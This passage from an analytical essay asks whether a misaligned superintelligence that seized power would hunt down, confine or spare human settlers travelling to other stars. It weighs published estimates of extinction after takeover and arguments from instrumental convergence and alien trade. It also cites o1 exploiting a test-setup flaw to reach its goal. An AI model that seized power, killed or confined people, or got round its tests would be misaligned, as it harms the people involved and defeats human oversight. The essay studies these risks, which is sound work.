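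But that AI would still want the settlers' star. If it valued what it could do there as much as what it does at home, claiming a star like the Sun would be worthwhile even if it took a thousand wasteful probes, as long as the star became useful within about 2,500 years. The AI would not chase the seed, but it could easily overrun the settlement. Its impatience would protect the settlers only if it were far more extreme, or if the AI also cared only about what happened close to home.

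Other goals are bounded, meaning that beyond some point more resources don't help. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2026) suggests that superintelligent AIs may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, which would help explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations (the Fermi paradox). Vallstrom's main evidence is that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Backup colonies also have diminishing returns. If each has a 90% chance of securing some outcome, two independent colonies give a 99% chance and three give 99.9%, so further colonies soon add little.

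Diminishing returns alone would not make an AI ignore a star, however. If the star yields more energy than the AI uses to get it, any AI that is even slightly better off with more energy should take it. An AI that already has a great deal of energy would gain little from the extra, but it would also barely miss the energy it used on probes. Something other than energy would have to hold it back, such as a fear that distant copies of itself might change their goals and become rivals.

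A firm upper limit on what the AI wants would better protect a settlement from being overrun, but not necessarily from pursuit. An AI that wanted only to win a million chess games would have no use for the settlers' sunlight once it had won them. But according to Tarsney, agents that are easy to please, because they find most outcomes nearly perfect, particularly want the power to protect themselves from the few very bad ones. An AI halfway to its million victories might see a rival superintelligence as one of the few things that could stop it, and send a probe after the settlers in case they built one.

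Yudkowsky also doubts that easygoing superintelligences would stay that way. AI companies want systems that solve hard problems, so if a company built an AI that did very little, the company would try again. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software that had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started the software itself, and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky sees this as a small example of the persistence that companies train into their systems.

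A lazy AI might also build an energetic one to do its work, since that could take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem for "satisficers", agents that accept any plan whose expected result is good enough. Building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is a very reliable way to get a good enough result.

Training could also give an AI a hundred jumbled goals. Yudkowsky thinks that at least one of them would probably benefit from a little more energy, however much the AI already had, and that this would be enough to make the AI enclose the Sun. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by contrast, argues that AIs trained on text expressing a great diversity of human values would need that diversity to remain adaptable and balanced. It criticizes predictions that treat an AI as a single optimizer with one overriding aim.

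The settlers' safety would depend on whether the AI's other goals restrained its pursuit of more energy. If none of those goals included concern for people, they might slow the AI's expansion or change its direction, but they would give it no particular reason to avoid an inhabited star. Even slight concern for humans could give it such a reason.

### How far does instrumental convergence reach?

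So far we have assumed particular goals for the AI and worked out what would follow. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict what an AI would do without knowing its goals, but several philosophers doubt that it lets us predict very much.

Like Thorstad, Gallow thinks that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, but Gallow emphasizes the drawbacks of pursuing it. Trying to become a billionaire, for instance, would take too much time and might fail. Gallow argues that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so even if a superintelligence found everything easy, we couldn't assume that the drawbacks would be minor without knowing its desires. An AI that mainly wanted to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to deal with humanity. The energy figures above don't rule this out, since they measure only energy. But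 an AI that could hand the chase to a separate machine might not have to interrupt its calculations.

To test what a superintelligence would pursue, Gallow supposes that its desires are random, so knowing how much it likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. In any one-off choice between two options, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. So if all we know is that a superintelligence must choose between chasing a seed and leaving it, we should consider both equally likely. If it can also watch the seed from a distance, it has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing each of the three options.

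Gallow does find that the AI is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The three biases seem to conflict in the case of seeds. Destroying a settlement removes a source of surprises, which favours pursuit. But it is also irreversible, while an AI that waits can still attack later, at least until the settlers become too strong. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow told a reader who had asked about a different decision that it was hard to know which bias would outweigh the others.

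The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the AI's feelings about different outcomes are unrelated. An AI that likes a universe with a billion chess games in it will probably also like one with a billion and one. If goals usually work this way, an extra star will be useful to more AIs than Gallow's method suggests. Gallow has responded to complaints about the method by asking which probabilities the critics would use instead. That question is fair because, although training an AI on particular tasks is nothing like choosing its desires at random, nobody knows exactly which desires it would produce.

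Tarsney starts from weaker assumptions and finds more convergence. In his simplest definition, position A gives an agent more power than position B if the agent could bring about everything from A that it could from B, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But this definition doesn't rank killing the settlers against sparing them, because an AI that kills them may secure some stars but gives up every future in which they are alive.

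Tarsney also leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself will try to take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. The settlers and the AI would want different things, but for a long time they would have very little to compete for.

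Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes the model of regions and cheap lunches. Thorstad accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising, because we already knew that an AI with no concern for humans would treat them badly. The hard part is to show that a wide variety of AIs would do so, including some that do care about humans. The designers might give the region where humans live a high score, and the model offers no reason to think they would fail to do this.

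This is a serious objection to using the model as evidence that advanced AI will be disastrous. It is much less reassuring for settlers facing an AI that places little or no value on them, since they are already in the position of the coffee beans.

Another of Thorstad's objections still matters here, which is that such arguments make the AI wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to think in anything except simple sums. Philosophers have suggested many ways to resist trade-offs, such as avoiding risk, limiting how much any gain can count, or refusing certain actions outright. A misaligned AI might adopt some of these for its own reasons. For example, an AI that ignored very small probabilities would not chase a seed over a one-in-a-trillion danger, even though the arithmetic favours chasing it.

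Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow that AIs might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs to nation-states, which pursue power but do not destroy every competitor, perhaps because they value foreigners' welfare at least modestly. States also have more to fear from a war than the AI would, so the comparison is reassuring mainly if the AI also cares at least a little about the people it could destroy.

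## The case that slight concern would be enough to spare them

An AI might not have to care much about people to let them live. If sparing them took a billionth of its resources, slightly more than a billionth of its concern would be enough, provided it didn't also see them as a danger. Nearly everyone who has made this argument was thinking of people on Earth, and sparing those people would mainly mean a delay for the AI.

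### A preference worth a trillionth

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano estimated how much an AI would gain by killing humans. An AI that built up industry on Earth as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay it by about a month, during which the expansion of the universe would carry a little more matter out of its reach. He thought the gain from killing humans would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more.

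A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident an AI cared nothing for the civilization that created it.

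Yudkowsky agrees that sparing humanity would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep all of humanity alive. That is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and an AI that wanted people alive could support them even in a much smaller Solar System. But he and Soares think that getting an AI to want this, even slightly, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. In a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky compares it to asking for a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

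The comparison works if concern for people is intricate and engineers must build it on purpose. Christiano replies that humans have some kindness towards weaker creatures even though evolution did not specifically select for it.

### Concern for whom?

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But the AI might satisfy that concern by building an improved substitute for us, which Soares counts as killing us. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might remove wild animals' suffering and end up with something quite different from what they found.

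He and Yudkowsky give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement. An AI with a faint preference for free people getting what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that the AI's other preferences would distort a faint preference like this one, and that very few versions of it would leave people flourishing.

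*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* collects a longer exchange between Christiano and Soares. Christiano says that by kindness he means caring a little about whatever weak agents happen to exist and about what they themselves want. He thinks people feel this even for cows, beyond liking how they look, and that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to satisfying the wishes of weaker creatures. Soares doubts this. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano answers that ordinary people who saw that their help was unwelcome would try something else.

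Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours, and concludes that an AI would be very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that kindness is less of a fluke if ten separate things each push a species towards it. He adds that AIs are also pushed towards kindness, because developers train them on human writing and reward them for seeming kind. He concedes that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap. I think Christiano's case gives more reason to doubt Yudkowsky's conclusion than to expect that AIs will be kind, because one kind species is very little evidence about machines.

 

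Whether an AI's concern would protect a seed depends a good deal on whom the AI cares about. An AI that merely liked humans to exist could keep some at home and would not need a distant settlement. It might not even need living people. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humanity will probably survive with little power, notes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that wanted to improve people would even have a reason to go after the settlers, unlike an indifferent AI. Concern clearly protects a seed only if it extends to the particular people on board and what they want.

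### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt put probabilities on the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He assumes misaligned AIs have taken over and asks how many people die. The probabilities are his personal guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

He argues that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The AIs could build at full speed until they were able to make shelters, then move people into them and carry on building, even if that meant boiling the oceans. Saving Earth would take more of those resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a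 trillionth.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is then

85% × 80% ≈ 70%

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on sparing people, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might not want rapid growth. After allowing for both, he puts the chance that industry kills everyone at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, which brings the chance of extinction to about 25%. He expects about half of all people to die on average.

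The 85% estimate depends less on AIs' concern for humans than it appears to. In a later discussion, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He relied more on the possibility that others would reward AIs for sparing humans. He had also become somewhat less optimistic overall, raising his estimate of the chance that industry causes something like extinction to about 25%.

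Greenblatt's figures don't carry over directly to seeds. He defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover, so one craft with living people aboard would prevent it, whatever happened on Earth. Killing a crew that left decades ago would also not help an AI seize power. But Greenblatt assumes that the AIs already have complete power over people, and a seed beyond their reach might become dangerous.

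### Lower figures

A commenter on Redwood Research's post who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that the AI would have even slight concern for humans at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. The commenter gave only about a 1% chance to concern that came from training, arguing that developers skilled enough to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover.

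The same reader gave an example of concern that might be enough to help. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every living person it kills, gains 10 points from whatever humans would do with a star, and gains 1,000 points from using the star itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from 8 million stars, so it would accept a delay to save them. But it would take the star of a settlement of 500 people, because it would gain 1,000 points and lose only 510. It would spare the star if more than 990 people lived there, unless it could move them somewhere smaller. A small crew would therefore have reason to increase its numbers before the AI's machines arrived.

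Another critic objected that an AI with slight concern for humans need not give them a slight share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could be several galaxies, and an AI might mildly prefer that humans survive but want the galaxies much more. Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up that fraction however many resources the AI has. The two sides' most important disagreement is probably over whether an AI would have that willingness, and nobody has shown that training would produce it.

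In 2026 John Clark Levin gave a more polarized forecast than Greenblatt's. Levin put 63% on a superintelligence killing less than 1% of people, 29% on extinction or the survival of only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and 8% on anything in between. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50%.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. These arguments concern people in the AI's way, so they don't apply to settlers light-years away who aren't resisting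 anything. Levin's other argument does apply to them, because it is that today's AIs often defy people when they lapse into delusion or a malicious persona, so a rogue superintelligence might kill even when it gained nothing by it.

### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt and Christiano both make exceptions for impatient AIs. If a month's delay seems to an AI to waste more than a millionth of everything it wants, slight concern won't make it wait. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and more interested in making deals. Sparing a seed requires no delay, because the AI can build at home as fast as it likes and leave one distant star out of its later plans. An impatient AI could therefore kill everyone on Earth and still spare the settlers.

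Several AIs might also race each other for resources. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI that grew a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. Competition could also reduce AIs' concern for humans over time, if the AIs that seized resources most ruthlessly built the most successors. A distant seed would be safe from the early rush, because no AI would gain by stopping to deal with it. It would be in more danger if the race continued among the stars, because a rival might take any sunlight that an AI left for the settlers.

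An AI that cares slightly about the humans might still never get around to sparing them. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations are bad at carrying out small priorities that take little effort and are unrelated to their other work, though he thinks AIs are unlikely to fail in this way. Sparing a seed requires no action for a long time, but eventually the AI's replicating probes would need a rule against using inhabited stars. An AI that forgot to include the rule could send it later by radio, which travels faster than any probe, but it would have to remember before the probes arrived.

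Active hostility is the worst exception for seeds, because hunting them would take few resources, just as sparing them would. The wasteful chase worked out earlier used a fortieth of a second of the Sun's output, less than a billion-billionth of what the Sun gives off in a billion years. Even an AI that disliked humans very slightly would therefore have reason to hunt the seeds. Greenblatt thinks hostility is unlikely but possible, since humans feature so prominently in training that an AI might form strange preferences about them. He puts the chance of hostility causing many deaths at about 8%. Slight concern is presumably more likely than slight dislike because AIs are trained on human writing and rewarded for helpfulness, not because sparing humans would take few resources.

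### A settlement that keeps growing

Leaving a settlement its star would mean giving up far less than saving Earth would. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. If each has 100 billion stars, one star is about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the total. Greenblatt's upper estimate of the loss from the delay on Earth is a billionth of the total, or 400 billion stars. Even the peach-buyer might give up one star for people it mildly liked.

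But settlers may not stay at one star. If they doubled the number of stars they occupied every 5,000 years, they would have 100 billion in less than 200,000 years. Each new star would also give them another place to build a superintelligence or launch probes. An AI willing to give up one star for humans might be unwilling to give up a galaxy, or to risk losing several.

It could respond by tolerating the settlers but limiting their growth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts roughly this for humanity in general. People might live very well on their small share, but could never grow to match the AIs in charge. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a 2025 forum survey, lists several versions. In one, an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. In others, it blocks rival AIs and human space settlement, through either a surveillance state or minimal intervention, while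 human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count a loss of control like this as doom.

The AI could confine settlers to one star system without visiting them, by occupying the stars around it and stopping any craft that left. That would protect its resources, but only guards or surveillance inside the settlement could stop the settlers from building a superintelligence. Soares thought an AI was unlikely to leave humanity alive but confined to the Solar System with primitive technology. Carl Shulman replied that leaving humanity a small share of resources need not involve either restriction, since an AI could avoid both while giving up little. This is less certain to hold for a seed, which is harder to police.

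Some people doubt that such an arrangement would last. One critic of the survey argued that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way end up dead. The survey's author replied that humans wiped out their closest competitors but preserve many other species that are small obstacles. A commenter on the disempowerment essay thought the balance very fragile, because slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would mean a real share of power.

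The balance looks less fragile for a seed. The value of a single star and the value of a thousandth of everything differ by about 17 powers of ten, and an AI whose concern fell anywhere between them would neither kill the settlers nor give them real power. This range leaves out the danger the settlers might pose, and the AI might need far more concern to spare them despite it.

### Leaving existing people alone

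An AI might spare settlers without valuing humans as such. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture may well come to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count morally. Such an AI would see no point in creating humans if none existed, but it would leave them alone because they already do, and would do the same for an intelligent octopus species.

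The commenter also answers the worry that a superintelligence would optimize such scruples away. The first AIs to take power may have messy values, as people do. If they then build more powerful successors to carry out those values, they will try not to build anything that violates their principles, even if this seems wasteful. But this assumes that the first AIs have such principles, and seizing a planet from its inhabitants is some evidence that they don't.

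The human record is not very encouraging either, since people spend money on animal welfare but far more on meat, eggs and cheese. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that farm animals suffer because people have a use for them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. This reply applies better to settlers than to people on Earth, at least until the AI wants the settlers' star.

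Respect for boundaries would suit a seed better than most kinds of concern, because the AI would only have to stay away. It would not have to rescue a starving colony, for example. But this respect might have limits. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one participant imagined a planet of conscious beings who hoped above all to build a machine that would turn them all, children included, into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. An AI that respected settlers in most matters might likewise want to use force to stop a settlement from building a rival superintelligence.

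It is also unclear when a seed would start to count as somebody. A ship carrying adults would count from launch, and uploaded minds might count if they were running. Frozen embryos might not count until the first children were born. An AI with this kind of respect could then destroy the embryos in flight without breaking its own rule, but would have to leave the colony they became alone twenty years after landing.

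## The case that other civilizations would pay for or reward mercy

An AI without even slightly kind values might still spare humans if it expected to gain from doing so. The settlers could offer it something in return, or it might one day meet another civilization that wanted humans to survive and would reward it for sparing them.

### Could the settlers pay their own way?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the economics of bandits and dictators to a misaligned AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Stealing saves the AI the price, so it will hold back only if stealing has some drawback. Thompson looks for such a drawback in four situations, each worse for people than the last.

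In the mildest situation Thompson imagines, a human government can still punish the AI, and will do so if tolerating the theft would be worse than punishing it. After a takeover, no government could do this. In the second situation, there are several equally strong AIs. People can respond to theft by moving to a rival's territory, so the local AI may take only a little to keep them. In the third, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so the AI may do better by taxing them than by taking everything.

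Suppose the AI gets S in the year it steals everything, s in each later year from people who have given up, and T in each year if it taxes them instead. It taxes them if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI taxes people as long as δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

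In the bleakest situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance, and does so if

β ≥ I / E

Here E is what the AI gains from the trade, I is what it gets by leaving people alone, and β is how much the delay reduces the value of the zinc. If the condition fails, the AI ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

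This seems encouraging for a seed, whose passengers have already left and own very little, but trade over such distances would be nearly worthless. Suppose the AI pays a settlement 20 light-years away by radioing it a useful design, and the settlers send back zinc at half the speed of light. The AI waits 60 years. If it values each year 1% less than the year before, β is about 0.55, so the trade has to be worth at least 1.8 times as much as ignoring the settlers. Accelerating a kilogram of zinc to that speed also takes hundreds of millions of times the energy needed to refine it. The settlers could sell information more easily, but apart from facts about themselves, they would probably know little that a superintelligence didn't.

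Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want human labour. Even if the AI is better at mining than people, it may have better uses for its computing power. This works only if the AI can't easily build more miners and the people aren't living on top of something worth more than what they produce. Settlers around a star don't meet the second condition. Humanity today uses about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. If the settlers built an economy as big as Earth's and handed over all its energy, the AI would still get about 19 trillion times as much by enclosing the star. In Thompson's terms, s would be far larger than T, and taxation would not be the better choice however patient the AI was.

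Thompson also suggests that if an AI didn't want people's resources, they could bribe it to limit the harm it did by accident. To keep their star, the settlers would have to offer the AI more than the whole star was worth to it, with only a tiny fraction of the star's light to offer. Until the AI wanted the star, it might ignore them because they had so little, though the model leaves out the danger they might pose. Any payment for their safety would therefore have to come from someone much richer.

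### Buyers among the stars

As the AI spread through space, it might reach the edge of another civilization's territory. If that civilization cared about humans, it could offer a few stars in exchange for some living humans. An AI that wanted only paperclips would accept if the stars let it make more paperclips than it lost by keeping people alive. Payment by aliens is one of the outside rewards Greenblatt had in mind in his notes for Redwood Research.

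Soares finds a sale of this kind plausible. He expects evolved minds to have more in common with each other than with an AI produced by machine learning, so some aliens might feel compassion for humans despite their recklessness. But he points out that the AI wouldn't need to keep people alive to make the sale. It could scan people's brains as it killed them, store the scans, and let the aliens revive whoever they chose. The scans would need no sunlight. The AI could collect billions of them on Earth without looking for any seeds, and if it later reached a settled star, it could scan the settlers and then take the star.

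Stored brains are a good substitute for living settlers if the aliens only want humans to exist, but a poor one if the aliens object to killing or care about what the settlers want. Such buyers might refuse to pay for scans and pay only for people the AI had left alone, because paying for scans would encourage other AIs to kill and scan their own makers.

The prospect of selling humans to aliens could also give an AI a weak motive to capture the seeds. Aliens who found free humans elsewhere would have less reason to buy stored ones, so an AI that planned to sell humans would prefer to be the only supplier. The motive is weak because most seeds would not travel far enough to meet aliens before the AI's territory surrounded them, and the AI would then control access to the settlers anyway.

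### Sparing the weak to impress the strong

Another civilization could also reward the AI for sparing humans without wanting any humans itself. The forum essay *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* starts from the AI's uncertainty about who else is out there, how strong they are and what they expect of strangers. It argues that an AI that had kept its makers alive could point to them as evidence of restraint. One that had killed them might look like a ruthless maximizer, and others might attack it or exclude it from trade and alliances. Sparing humans would be a precaution that takes few resources and can be reversed later.

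*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) presents such reasons directly to an unfriendly superintelligence, telling it that exterminating humanity is against its interests. If the reasons are good, though, a superintelligence would presumably find them by itself.

The argument works only if the AI meets someone who cares how it treated its makers. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that humanity send radio messages asking other civilizations to favour AIs that had treated their creators well, and promising to do the same for theirs. One commenter objects that any civilization more advanced than ours would either already have an aligned AI or be an AI. An AI that had killed its own makers probably wouldn't object to another doing the same. Soares makes a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned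 AI, which would leave many that might object, though perhaps not very strongly. The forum essay compares humans' possible standing with that of the whales Australia does not want Japan to hunt, and the two countries have kept trading throughout that dispute.

The aliens would also need evidence that the AI could not forge. The essay reports a friend's objection that the AI might simply wire people to smile for the cameras. If faking human happiness took less effort than providing it, the AI might kill everyone and fake the evidence, and aliens who expected this would ignore such evidence. The essay gives no strong answer, except that an AI with a good record would want to make that record easy to inspect.

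Aliens could learn a little from old light about how the AI had treated humans. Suppose the AI expands at half the speed of light and meets another civilization 250 million light-years from Earth. Light that left Earth during the takeover would have arrived there 250 million years before the AI, and nothing the AI did afterwards could alter it. To see Earth as more than a point, the aliens would need telescopes spread over about 100 million kilometres, which a civilization that owned whole galaxies could probably build. They might then learn how the takeover went, but they would learn much less about how people fared later, because by then the AI could control what there was to see.

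Even an honest record might not show how the AI would treat an equal. Many people deal honestly in business but eat meat, and an AI could be gentle with humans but break every treaty it signed. The essay concedes that sparing humans may take too little of the AI's resources to prove much, like a small donation from a billionaire. Greater generosity would be more convincing, but for a seed that might mean giving the settlers room to spread to other stars, which is what would make them dangerous.

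Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that advanced AIs might not need records, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust. The essay replies that an AI would be foolish to open its mind to a stranger who might be stronger or more deceptive, whereas showing its living creators would expose nothing. This reply seems good for a first meeting, but two civilizations that share a border for billions of years have a long time to find safer ways of checking on each other.

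The AI might be able to build a good reputation without any seeds. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a forum piece that argues against preserving most of humanity, concedes that some of the usual reasons for preservation justify keeping some humans, though far fewer than are alive now. A few thousand people in the Solar System would be easier to protect and display than a colony 20 light-years away. The seeds would matter mainly because killing them could damage that reputation. If the AI kept a small human population at home and destroyed everyone who had escaped, it would seem to be imprisoning humans more than protecting them.

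### Rules among advanced civilizations

The AI's future neighbours might enforce rules about the treatment of weaker beings even if they had no interest in humans. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humanity is probably not alone in the whole of existence, and calls whatever beings are dominant at the largest scale the "cosmic host". They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulation operators or even gods. They might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions, because advanced minds end up wanting similar things or because they have agreed on rules through dealing with each other.

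A young civilization beyond the host's reach could come within it later, for example by meeting more advanced aliens, so it has a selfish reason to follow the rules before then. Bostrom thinks the host might welcome a cooperative AI as a trading partner even if its goals differed from the host's, but might not want a quarrelsome one.

Bostrom is writing about what sort of AI humans should build, and a rule protecting an AI's makers is only one of many the host might have. The rules might reflect the wishes of the most powerful members. They might forbid anyone to release an uncontrolled superintelligence, in which case the AI could claim to be enforcing them when it attacked settlers who were building one. He also considers whether failures of alignment tend to produce AIs with the same goal everywhere. A host made up mostly of such AIs might prefer a newcomer that had also escaped its makers'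 control.

Much of Bostrom's case for a host rests on simulations and other universes, whose inhabitants the AI would not meet in the ordinary way. He thinks the existence of other civilizations in the observable universe is far from certain and arguably unlikely. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds think alike.

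### Would witnesses be safer?

Settlers who had escaped the takeover could keep warning other civilizations about it after every transmitter on Earth had stopped. *Warning Aliens* shows how such a warning might arrive before the AI. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a radio message would get there 280,000 years before a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light. Any inhabitants could use the time to strengthen their defences, and might punish the AI if it had exterminated humanity.

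Whether this protects the settlers depends on what they have to report. An AI that had treated people on Earth well would benefit from having free humans confirm it, but one that had killed everyone there would be sparing the only people who could describe what it did. Aliens would also have more reason to believe the settlers' accusations than their praise, because the AI could build sham colonies that praised it but would be unlikely to build ones that accused it, though a rival might. The witness argument therefore protects settlers most when the AI already had reasons to be merciful.

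Killing the settlers to silence them would work only if the AI reached them before they broadcast their story. Killing them afterward would give the AI something else to hide. This suggests that the settlers should broadcast early, but doing so could also reveal their location to the AI.

The signal would also have to be strong enough for aliens to read. One commenter on *Warning Aliens* asked whether all of humanity could get a readable message to Andromeda with present technology, and nobody produced a calculation. A small craft would find it much harder, and the nearest listeners may be far beyond Andromeda. If nobody heard the settlers, they could testify only by surviving until the aliens arrived. By then the AI might have surrounded them for hundreds of millions of years, long enough to coach them, breed them to be grateful or replace them with actors. The aliens would have little reason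 to regard them as independent witnesses. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* adds that the AI might fear humans would side with a rival civilization at first contact, which would give it another reason to get rid of them before anyone arrives.

### A reward half a billion years away

How long the AI would have to wait depends on how common expanding civilizations are. The best-known estimate is from Hanson, Martin and colleagues' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They assume that some civilizations expand in all directions at the same steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only when they meet each other. Evolution has to get through several very unlikely steps to produce one, so the chance that one has arisen in a given region rises steeply with time. With six such steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time multiplies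 the chance by 64.

They then assume that humanity has appeared at a fairly typical date for a civilization about to expand. They also infer that aliens expand at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible in our sky. On these assumptions, our descendants could meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In a simulation with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the waiting times runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years, and about 1% are shorter than 19 million years. With twelve steps and a higher speed, the middle half runs from 190 million to 880 million years. The model makes no assumption about whether civilizations fight or trade after they meet.

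Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and offers a simpler model without them. In this model, half the universe would be full by now if about one civilization per million galaxies had started expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. Since nothing seems to have filled our region, expansionist civilizations may be very rare, and the AI's nearest neighbour may be very far away.

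A superintelligence and a civilization that would reward its mercy might never meet. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) calculates the border between two expanding civilizations and finds that slow or distant ones never reach each other, because the expansion of the universe eventually outpaces them. By his figures, two civilizations that set out today at half the speed of light would each get about 8 billion light-years, measured by today's distances. If they started more than about 17 billion light-years apart, neither could ever reward the other.

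The AI's estimate of whether other civilizations exist would depend partly on how it reasoned from its own existence. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, compares several approaches. One uses our existence as evidence for theories with more observers, and makes it almost certain that there are many expanding civilizations we could one day meet or see. Another is based on how typical we would be among all observers, and gives about 85% confidence that there are no such civilizations, though this depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Cook also finds that an agent that expects to gain a lot by trading with others may act as if they exist even when they probably don't.

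An AI would have to be extraordinarily patient to care about rewards this distant. For the impatient AI described earlier, which discounts by 1% a year, a reward 500 million years away would keep a fraction of its value that, written as a decimal, has more than two million zeros after the point. At a discount rate of one part in ten million a year, the reward would keep about 2 × 10⁻²² of its value. At one part in a billion a year, it would keep 61%.

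For an AI that patient, the hope of a reward could easily outweigh the loss of a star. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that it meets a civilization in 500 million years that rewards it because it spared a particular settlement. Sparing the settlement is worth a star if

1/1,000,000 × 0.61 × reward > 1 star

which means a reward of more than about 1.6 million stars. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each expanding civilization will end up with at least 100,000 galaxies, and they count about 100 million stars in an average one. The smallest would then own ten trillion stars and could provide the reward with about a six-millionth of them.

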